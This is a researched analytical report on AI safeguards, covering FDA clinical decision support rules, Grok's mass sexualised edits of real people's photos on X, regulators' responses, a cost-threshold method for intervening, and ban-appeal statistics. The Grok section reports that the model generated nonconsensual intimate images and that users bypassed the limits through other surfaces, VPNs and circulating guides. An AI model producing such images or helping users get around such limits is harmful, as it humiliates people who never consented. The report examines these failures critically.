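The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but the law exempts certain tools for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for the exemption:

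1. The software doesn't process medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

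Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third condition, and the FDA says it meets the definition of a device. A triage tool for patients can therefore be a device even if it gives the same advice as an exempt tool for doctors. It may not need approval before release, because the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software.

The FDA also became more lenient towards clinicians' tools in January. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that critics had accused the 2022 version of holding back new products.

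If Penda offered AI Consult in the United States, much of its advice might qualify for the exemption, because the tool reads typed notes and single measurements, addresses a clinician and gives a reason for each colour. However, the FDA says software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the advice. A yellow alert about long-term blood pressure treatment would therefore qualify more easily than a red alert about an infant who needs oxygen.

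Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. An ethics committee approved the trial, and an independent safety board monitored it and could recommend stopping it.

The fourth US condition concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a product could meet it even if most users never check the advice. In Kano, health workers were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Regulators could ask vendors to measure how often clinicians reject harmful advice. In the 2024 records from Penda, clinicians kept harmful advice out of the final notes in 48 of 115 cases.

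## Grok's image limits on X and in its own app

When users of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, those people had no equivalent of the clinician at Penda, who can stop bad advice before it affects the patient. Many probably learned of a request only after the result was public.

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It works in its own app and website and inside X, which Musk also owns. On 29 December 2025, X launched a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav. A user could reply to a woman's photo, tag Grok's account and ask it to put her in a bikini. Grok's account then posted the altered picture in the same public thread, where her friends and colleagues could see it.

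### How many images Grok made

The most detailed estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, which randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

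The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging ages add to the uncertainty.

The 3 million figure counts images rather than victims, and one woman may appear in dozens of them. The CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*, which also reports that Musk reposted generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis. The CCDH did not examine the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, so some images may have been jokes that users made about themselves. Even if only one in ten was an edit that the person had not agreed to, Grok made about 27,000 such images a day. The estimate also excludes images made in the separate Grok app,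 which doesn't publish them.

It also doesn't show how many users made the requests. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes their targets as including celebrities, politicians and women who had posted ordinary photos online. The Guardian found that people also used Grok to make pornographic videos of women and pictures of women being shot, according to eWeek's *Grok Restricts Image Generation After Backlash Over Explicit AI Imagery*.

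### What changed on each surface

X first responded with a warning. At the start of January, its Safety account announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Limits on the product followed on 9 and 14 January.

| Surface | From 9 January 2026 | From 14 January 2026 |
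|---|---|---|
| Replies by Grok's account on X | Behind payment | Editing real people into revealing clothing removed for everyone; other images behind payment; country block where such images are illegal |
| Image tool inside X | Left open | Country block where such images are illegal; unclear whether the removal applied here too |
| Separate Grok app and website | Left open, without payment | Reportedly still able to undress real people |
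| xAI's API | No limit announced | Not mentioned in X's statement about Grok's account |

The image features on X had been free, with daily limits, according to The Edge Singapore. On 9 January, people without a subscription who asked Grok for an edit began to receive the message "Image generation and editing are currently limited to paying subscribers". X had stopped only Grok's free image replies, and non-subscribers could still edit images elsewhere, as Belanger (2026) pointed out in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*. The Verge also reported that the other editing tools in X remained open to any user, as quoted in Mashable's *Grok says it has restricted image generation to subscribers after deepfake concerns* (2026). The message was therefore false, but many news outlets took it as an announcement that X had closed the feature to all non-subscribers.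 It may have led people to think the problem was closer to a solution than it was.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to put them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. TechSpot (2026) noted reports that users could easily get around the restriction. Engadget reported that Grok's separate app still undressed real people in images.

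In June, WIRED found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American official on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to bypassing the limits were also circulating publicly. The images may predate the limits, so they are better evidence of poor removal than of continued production.

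These reports show that gaps existed, but not how often requests succeeded. Measuring that would take many identical requests on each surface, from free and paid accounts in several countries, using photos of people who had agreed to take part. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, may have some of this evidence. It planned to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts and devices it managed, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), but its latest update on the case gives no results.

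A company can reasonably handle a forbidden request differently on different surfaces, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. At xAI, however, the surfaces differed in what users could make, and undressing a stranger in an image is no more acceptable in the app than on X. Limits on Grok's account on X also don't apply to other companies' software that uses the API, so unless xAI has a safeguard in the model or the API itself, protection depends on each deployer.

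### Payment as a safeguard

Payment makes users easier to trace. *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) notes that subscribers have given X their full account and payment details. This could deter people who fear the police and help investigators find those who aren't deterred. Many people who would type a cruel request on impulse also won't pay $8 to do it. A news report carried by LexisNexis (2026) described a noticeable decline in explicit deepfakes from Grok on the day the paywall appeared.

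But a fall in the number of images can overstate how much safer any one person is. Suppose 20 people would each ask Grok to undress the woman in a particular photo, and each has a 5% chance of being a subscriber. The paywall cuts the expected number of images by 95%, from 20 to one, but there is still about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 can get an image of her.

Payment also doesn't show whether the person in the photo consented to the edit, which is what makes the edit acceptable. Verified access makes sense for security professionals because a legitimate purpose can make an otherwise unacceptable request acceptable. Charging for access also means the company earns money from subscribers who want to misuse the feature. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that many women welcomed the change but objected that people who pay could still undress women in public threads.

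On 14 January X described the paywall as an "extra layer of protection", according to another report carried by LexisNexis. A paywall works better as an extra layer than as the only safeguard, because payment details on their own mostly help after the image exists. If the product already refuses the harmful edit, payment details can help trace the few people who get around the refusal.

### Country blocks and the move to another surface

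X's January measures included a block on such images in places where they are illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Companies often block content by country when national rules on speech and images differ, which avoids imposing the strictest country's law on everyone. This keeps the company from breaking local law, but it does less to protect the person in the photo, because the block presumably depends on where the requester is. A man in a country without such a law could still alter a photo of a woman in a country with one and send it to her colleagues. A requester in a blocked country could also use a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

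Leaving the app open gave people an easy alternative to X. TechSpot noted that anyone could still generate images there for free, and that the app doesn't share them publicly. This prevents one kind of harm, because a woman no longer finds the altered picture under her own post with strangers joking about it. But the user can save the image and send it to her employer or classmates, and she may not know it exists. Researchers who sample public posts can't count these images, so some of the decline on X after 9 January may have been a move to the app.

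### xAI's account and the official investigations

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now includes X, xAI and Grok. According to Bearing Drift's *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), the company says that people who made prohibited content with Grok deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards, and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police.

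This may be true of some of the worst images, but it does not explain the bikini pictures well, because people got those by asking for them in plain words. X did not announce a technical block on those edits until 14 January, more than two weeks after it introduced the feature, which suggests that users had little to get around before then.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies over Grok's sexual deepfakes on 23 November 2026. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the suits as the first by US states over such images, though California opened an investigation in January. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Virginia's attorney general calls the weak safeguards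 "not a failure but a feature". No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Ofcom's investigation, which began on 12 January, is also undecided, with no findings yet on the Grok images. In October Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had found that people could see pornography on X through some accounts without an age check, a problem unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom expects to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

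Ofcom's case doesn't include xAI. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that British law limits the regulator's power over illegal images that people make with standalone chatbots, so it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of deepfakes spreading on the social network. Ofcom therefore has the least power over the app, where xAI's limits seem to have been weakest. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Britain's privacy regulator has a separate investigation.

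The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission took no emergency action at the time, partly because X kept adjusting its filters, according to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*.

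That case was still open on 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as a separate product.

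Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster, temporarily banning Grok in January. Some bans ended after the company introduced safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

### Why warnings don't protect the person in the photo

A warning works only if the person who reads it changes their mind. Warnings deter some people who look for child sexual abuse material, but the person in a photo can't influence whether someone asking Grok to edit it heeds the warning. In its January statement, X threatened the people making these requests but gave the people in the photos no way to prevent an edit.

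Disclosure doesn't help the people pictured much either. Labeling an image as AI-generated keeps viewers from being deceived. On X, Grok's own account posted the pictures, so anyone in the thread could see that software had made them, and the women were still humiliated. The person in the photo never agreed to terms of use, receives no notice and can't appeal a decision to allow the edit. In the EU, people harmed by such images can complain to a national regulator, as IT-Online explains, but only once they know the images exist.

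Even the lawsuits aren't always framed around people without X accounts. The Virginia Attorney General's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* describes the case as one for "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X" and were misled about their safety. A woman who has never had an account wasn't misled in that way, though she would benefit if a court ordered the companies to add safeguards.

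A refusal that applies to every user on every surface protects the woman in the photo. It would also block some legitimate requests, because a model can't tell from a photo whether the person in it consented. Someone who wants to see themselves in a new swimsuit, or a shop with a willing model, would lose a convenience, but that loss is small compared with the harm a wrongly allowed edit does to someone who had no say. A product could make an exception for users who prove that the photo shows them, but a box marked "I have permission" would only record the requester's word.

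Platforms can also look for such images and stop them spreading, whether or not the requester cooperates. This helps with images that people share on a platform, but not with those they keep or send privately. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put such measures in place.

The EU now also regulates the making of the images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*). Providers must build in adequate technical safeguards before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The rule rightly depends on the consent of the person depicted, and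 it should apply to an app as much as to a social network.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. The ban does add something, since the Commission's case against X concerns how a platform handles risk, not the sale of the tool itself. But nine of the ten most popular sites for undressing people in photos were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge enforcement, but if those sites stay open, stricter limits on Grok will send some of its users there.

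## How to judge whether a product's enforcement fits its surface and users

Charging for Grok's image edits on X made users easier to trace, but it gave the people in the photos no say in whether their images were edited. Anyone can see this mismatch by comparing the harm with the action taken, without knowing how many images Grok made. This comparison is one step in the procedure below, which a buyer, auditor or regulator can apply to any AI product. The examples use an invented pharmacy chain that wants a chatbot on its website.

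### Seven steps

1. Name the users and everyone else the product can affect. The pharmacy's users include parents asking about a child's medicine and people in distress. The chatbot also affects the pharmacists, who will receive the questions it passes on.
2. List the harms, including those that enforcement can cause. A customer might take too much of a medicine. A carer might get a refusal at midnight when they need to know whether a second dose is safe.
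3. Find out what the product can see. The chatbot may know what a logged-in customer has bought, but not who is at the keyboard, and its filter may check only one message at a time.
4. Match each harm to an action that could prevent it, and ask who has to do something next. A ban does nothing for a customer who has taken an overdose, and an alert to the pharmacist works only while the shop is open.
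5. Estimate how often each action will be needless and how often the product will miss a real danger. Then weigh the two errors with the threshold rule below.
6. Check what happens after the action by following test cases to the end. The pharmacy could send an urgent message and time how long a pharmacist takes to reply. Only a test like this would reveal a fault such as the one that closed WhatsApp health chats when a user wrote "thanks".
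7. Test again whenever the model, a filter, the instructions or the interface changes. Compare results case by case, because an update that fixes 20 wrong refusals and causes 20 others leaves the total unchanged.

The first four steps are worth doing before step 5 because they need little data from the vendor, even though accuracy figures are easy to compare. A product that fails step 4 isn't worth testing further, since better accuracy would not make a ban useful to someone who has taken an overdose.

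### The threshold for intervening

A product can rarely be certain that a case is harmful, so its designers have to decide how much certainty is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the case is harmful, *F* the cost of a needless intervention and *M* the cost of a missed harm. An intervention is needless only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the case is harmful, so its expected cost is *pM*. Intervening is better when

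(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

The rule comes from medicine. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) used it to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Elkan (2001) derives the same threshold for classifiers in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that it can be right to act on a case that is probably harmless, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

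The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed harm is than a needless intervention. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. In the opening section's invented example of a billion users, about one flag in 1,000 was correct. Banning people on such a flag alone makes sense only if missing a dangerous user is at least about 1,000 times as bad as banning a harmless one.

The next table applies the rule to the question "How much of this painkiller is dangerous?" on four surfaces. All the harm values and probabilities are invented. One unit of harm is the annoyance of reading an unneeded helpline notice.

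| Surface | Possible harm | Action | *F* | *M* | Threshold | *p* | Intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | The user plans an overdose or has taken one | Show a helpline and ask whether anyone has taken the medicine | 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 2% | Yes |
| Raw API | The same, but in an unknown product | Block the request | 20 | 100 | 17% | 1% | No |
| Coding assistant | A wrong dose limit gets into hospital software | Leave the limit blank and ask for the hospital's figure | 2 | 100 | 2% | 5% | Yes |
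| Triage tool | The user delays treatment for an overdose | Tell the user to call a poison centre now | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | Yes |

Needlessly blocking an API request does more harm than needlessly showing a helpline notice, because the request may come from a pharmacist's reference tool, which then gives the pharmacist no answer. Blocking also prevents less harm, since an error code doesn't help someone in distress. It is better for the provider to answer and leave the safeguard to the deployer, who knows the product's users. That is safe only if the deployer has a safeguard, so a company that builds on an API has to do its own assessment.

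With the coding assistant, the danger is to the hospital's future patients and doesn't depend on the programmer's intentions, so a filter for suicidal users would not detect it. On the triage tool, *p* is high because many people who ask this question there have already taken the medicine.

Different actions on the same surface have different thresholds. Suppose the chatbot company could send an ambulance to the user's home, with *F* at 500 and *M* at 400. The threshold would be 56%, so a 2% risk would justify the helpline notice but not the ambulance.

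Nobody knows these values exactly, so a buyer should check how wrong they can be before the decision changes. The chatbot should show the notice as long as *M* is above 49, about a quarter of the assumed value of 200. An auditor who thinks 200 is too high can halve it and reach the same conclusion.

Pauker and Kassirer also considered a third option, testing before deciding, which creates two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. An AI product can likewise ask the user a question or send the case to a reviewer. This works well before a drastic step such as alerting a relative, but badly when the delay is itself dangerous, so the triage tool should give the poison centre's number before asking its questions.

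### Mistakes in applying the rule

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula with *M* in place of *B* and *F* in place of *H*, so *M* should include only the harm that the action would prevent. If half the people who see a helpline number ignore it, *M* is about half the harm.

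Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose one in 10 people who ask about a dangerous dose is at risk, and one in 10 of those would take an overdose. An analyst can set *p* at 10% and *M* at a tenth of the harm of an overdose, or set *p* at 1% and *M* at the full harm. Combining the 1% with the reduced harm would make the danger look ten times smaller than it is.

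A classifier's score may not be the right *p* for a particular surface. Suppose a filter was trained on data in which half the examples were harmful, and it gives a message a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 1,000 real messages is harmful, Elkan's method for adjusting to a new base rate multiplies those odds by 1/999. The adjusted odds are about 1 to 111, a probability of 0.9%, which is enough for the helpline notice in the table but far too low for the API block. This calculation assumes that harmful messages look the same in training and in use, and that harmless messages do too. A buyer can check that assumption only with real traffic.

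The hardest choice is whose losses to count. A company that counts only its own may treat a needless ban as one lost subscription, while the user may lose months of work. It may also undervalue harm to people who aren't its customers, such as the women in Grok's pictures. A vendor should count the harm to everyone named in the first step and be able to say how it weighed that harm.

### What ban and appeal figures can show

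Vendors rarely publish *p*, *F* or *M*, but some publish counts of enforcement actions. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals for July to December 2024. Users appealed about 3.3% of bans, and Anthropic reversed about 4.2% of the appealed bans, or about 0.14% of all bans.

The rate of wrongful bans is probably between 0.14% and 4.2%, because innocent users are more likely than spammers to appeal, but not all of them do. The lower figure would be correct if Anthropic decided every appeal correctly and every unappealed ban was justified, which would mean 1,500 wrongful bans. The higher figure would be correct if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, which would mean about 46,000.

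A company can also reject a valid appeal. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts and asked affected users still locked out to open a support ticket.

The word "wrongful" also needs a definition. According to its appeals page, Anthropic may ban an account because someone created it in a country where Claude isn't available. Such a ban can be correct under the rules even though the user has harmed nobody. These figures also exclude the dangerous accounts that Anthropic left open.

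The later figures show a large change:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals as share of bans | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
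| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. The bans may have become less accurate, reviewers may have become more lenient, or one faulty filter may have caused many wrongful bans. Such faults can go unnoticed for weeks. A bug in the chat service Discord may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans from May until the company disclosed it in July (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*).

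The periods may not be fully comparable either. Beside the ban count, Anthropic's August 2025 update mentioned only breaches of the Usage Policy, while the January 2026 update also mentioned the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. If Anthropic began to count more kinds of ban, part of the increase isn't new enforcement.

OpenAI's figures are even less useful for judging its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of reports to NCMEC (126,597 for the first half of 2026), but not the number of bans, appeals or reversals. Its EU reports contain more detail. However, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company records warnings under "suspension" and may list several actions for a single piece of content. The suspension totals therefore include people who never lost access.

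Social media companies have reversed 30% of the 165 million content moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent bodies that reviewed disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 74% of the decisions it could examine in the year to September 2026, up from 59% in its previous report, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

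These rates suggest that the result depends on who reviews the decision. They don't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate than a social network's decisions, because most of those decisions probably concern single posts, and the cases that reach an outside body come from users determined enough to pursue them. An outside review of some of Anthropic's rejected appeals would show whether its own reviewers are too strict.

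The best way to estimate the rate of wrongful bans is to have independent reviewers check a random sample of all bans, whether or not anyone appealed. As a hypothetical example, suppose they checked 1,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found 20 mistakes. The estimated rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, or roughly 150,000 to 350,000 wrongful bans. Checking a sample of that size would cost little, and a buyer would learn far more from it than from the 42,000 reversals. The same method would work for OpenAI's police referrals, for which the company has published only a count.

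### Evidence to ask a vendor for

| Request | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Error rates by surface and user group | Needless interventions and missed harms, with the number and origin of the test cases |
| Notice of changes | The date and expected effect of each change to the model, its filters or the model it falls back on |
| Appeal times | The median wait and the wait for the slowest tenth |
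| Human-review capacity | The number of reviewers, their languages and hours, and the cases each handles in a day |
| Logs | The request, the rule it triggered, the model that answered and any reviewer's decision |
| A trial on the buyer's own traffic | Access to the product with the same filters that customers will have |

An average can hide a serious problem for a small group. If security staff send 2% of a company's requests and the product wrongly blocks 30% of theirs but 0.4% of everyone else's, the overall rate of wrongful blocks is only about 1%, even though the security team would find the product almost unusable.

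Unannounced changes make earlier tests unreliable, as Codex customers learned when OpenAI rerouted their work to a weaker model. A contract can require the vendor to announce changes and to record in each log entry which model answered. Logs also let an auditor reconstruct a disputed decision months later. But they may contain medical or legal secrets, so the buyer should agree with the vendor in advance on who can read them and when the vendor will delete them.

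Published promises about appeals are vague. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can. OpenAI says it "may notify" users of an action and its reasons, and gives no time limit for an appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people wrongly banned from Facebook or Instagram can often appeal only to another AI system. If that system has the same weakness as the first, an appeal does little to correct the mistake.

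A rough calculation shows whether a vendor's review capacity is plausible. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months, or about 2,200 a day. If each took a person ten minutes, Anthropic would need about 70 full-time reviewers. A vendor with that many appeals and five reviewers must be deciding most of them automatically or in seconds.

A buyer should also ask how far a ban reaches. In November 2026 a developer lost his whole Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. According to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026), Google said its systems against account hijacking had caused the ban by mistake and that it had nothing to do with AI use. Google also said that misuse of Gemini or Antigravity disables only that service, after a warning. That limit is sensible because a mistaken flag on a coding request shouldn't cut anyone off from their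 email. But the incident shows that a buyer has to ask about every system that can lock users out, not only those that enforce rules on AI use.

Tests on the buyer's own traffic are the most valuable evidence because results depend so much on the test cases, as the very different miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode showed. The pharmacy could take 3,000 past customer questions, remove the names, and ask the chatbot each one in the customer's own words, since a change of format can alter triage results. If the chatbot wrongly refuses none of them, the true rate of wrong refusals is probably below 0.1%. The rule of thumb is that after *n* random tests without an error, the error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

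Past questions will contain few emergencies, so pharmacists would have to write some. Even if the chatbot handles all 300 of these emergencies correctly, it could still miss up to 1% of similar cases. That may be too many when a miss can kill, and the test would not cover dangers the pharmacists hadn't thought of. The pharmacy should keep checking a sample of real conversations after launch.

### Outside yardsticks

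*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules and its wider effects on people. NIST based the list on three workshops it held and a review of 87 papers.

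Rao and colleagues warn that most pre-release testing takes place in controlled settings that can't account for real use. They also say validated monitoring methods are still at an early stage. A buyer can use the six categories to find gaps in a vendor's monitoring, but the categories don't specify an acceptable error rate.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft published in August 2026, is closer to the procedure above. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals, so it suits a pharmacy and a software firm equally well. However, a vendor that designs its own assessment can choose goals it already meets, and two firms' results may not be comparable.

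Other guidance covers benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft meant to make such tests more valid and easier to repeat. A July guide from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, including refusals, so a vendor that follows it may still not know whether its filters work.

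The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months, among other duties. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The list includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, so it may cover a triage tool but usually not a general chatbot or a coding assistant. Compliance shows that a deployer has people and records in place, but it doesn't measure how often those people make the right decision.

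ChatGPT will face a different check sooner, under the EU's Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated it a very large online search engine, so by January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to minors and to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation also brings independent audits and access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. An audit limited to search could miss a suicidal user's long conversation if ChatGPT never searched the web during it. How far the duties extend will depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI.

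Independent product ratings are easier to use, because a parent can act on one at once. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit, rates AI products by their risk to children, and in September 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and teenagers "high risk". But a single grade doesn't show whether a product misses dangers or refuses needlessly, and it is little guide to how the same model behaves behind an API or in a coding assistant. A rating also covers the product only as it was when tested, so a school that relies on one should check whether the vendor has changed the model since.
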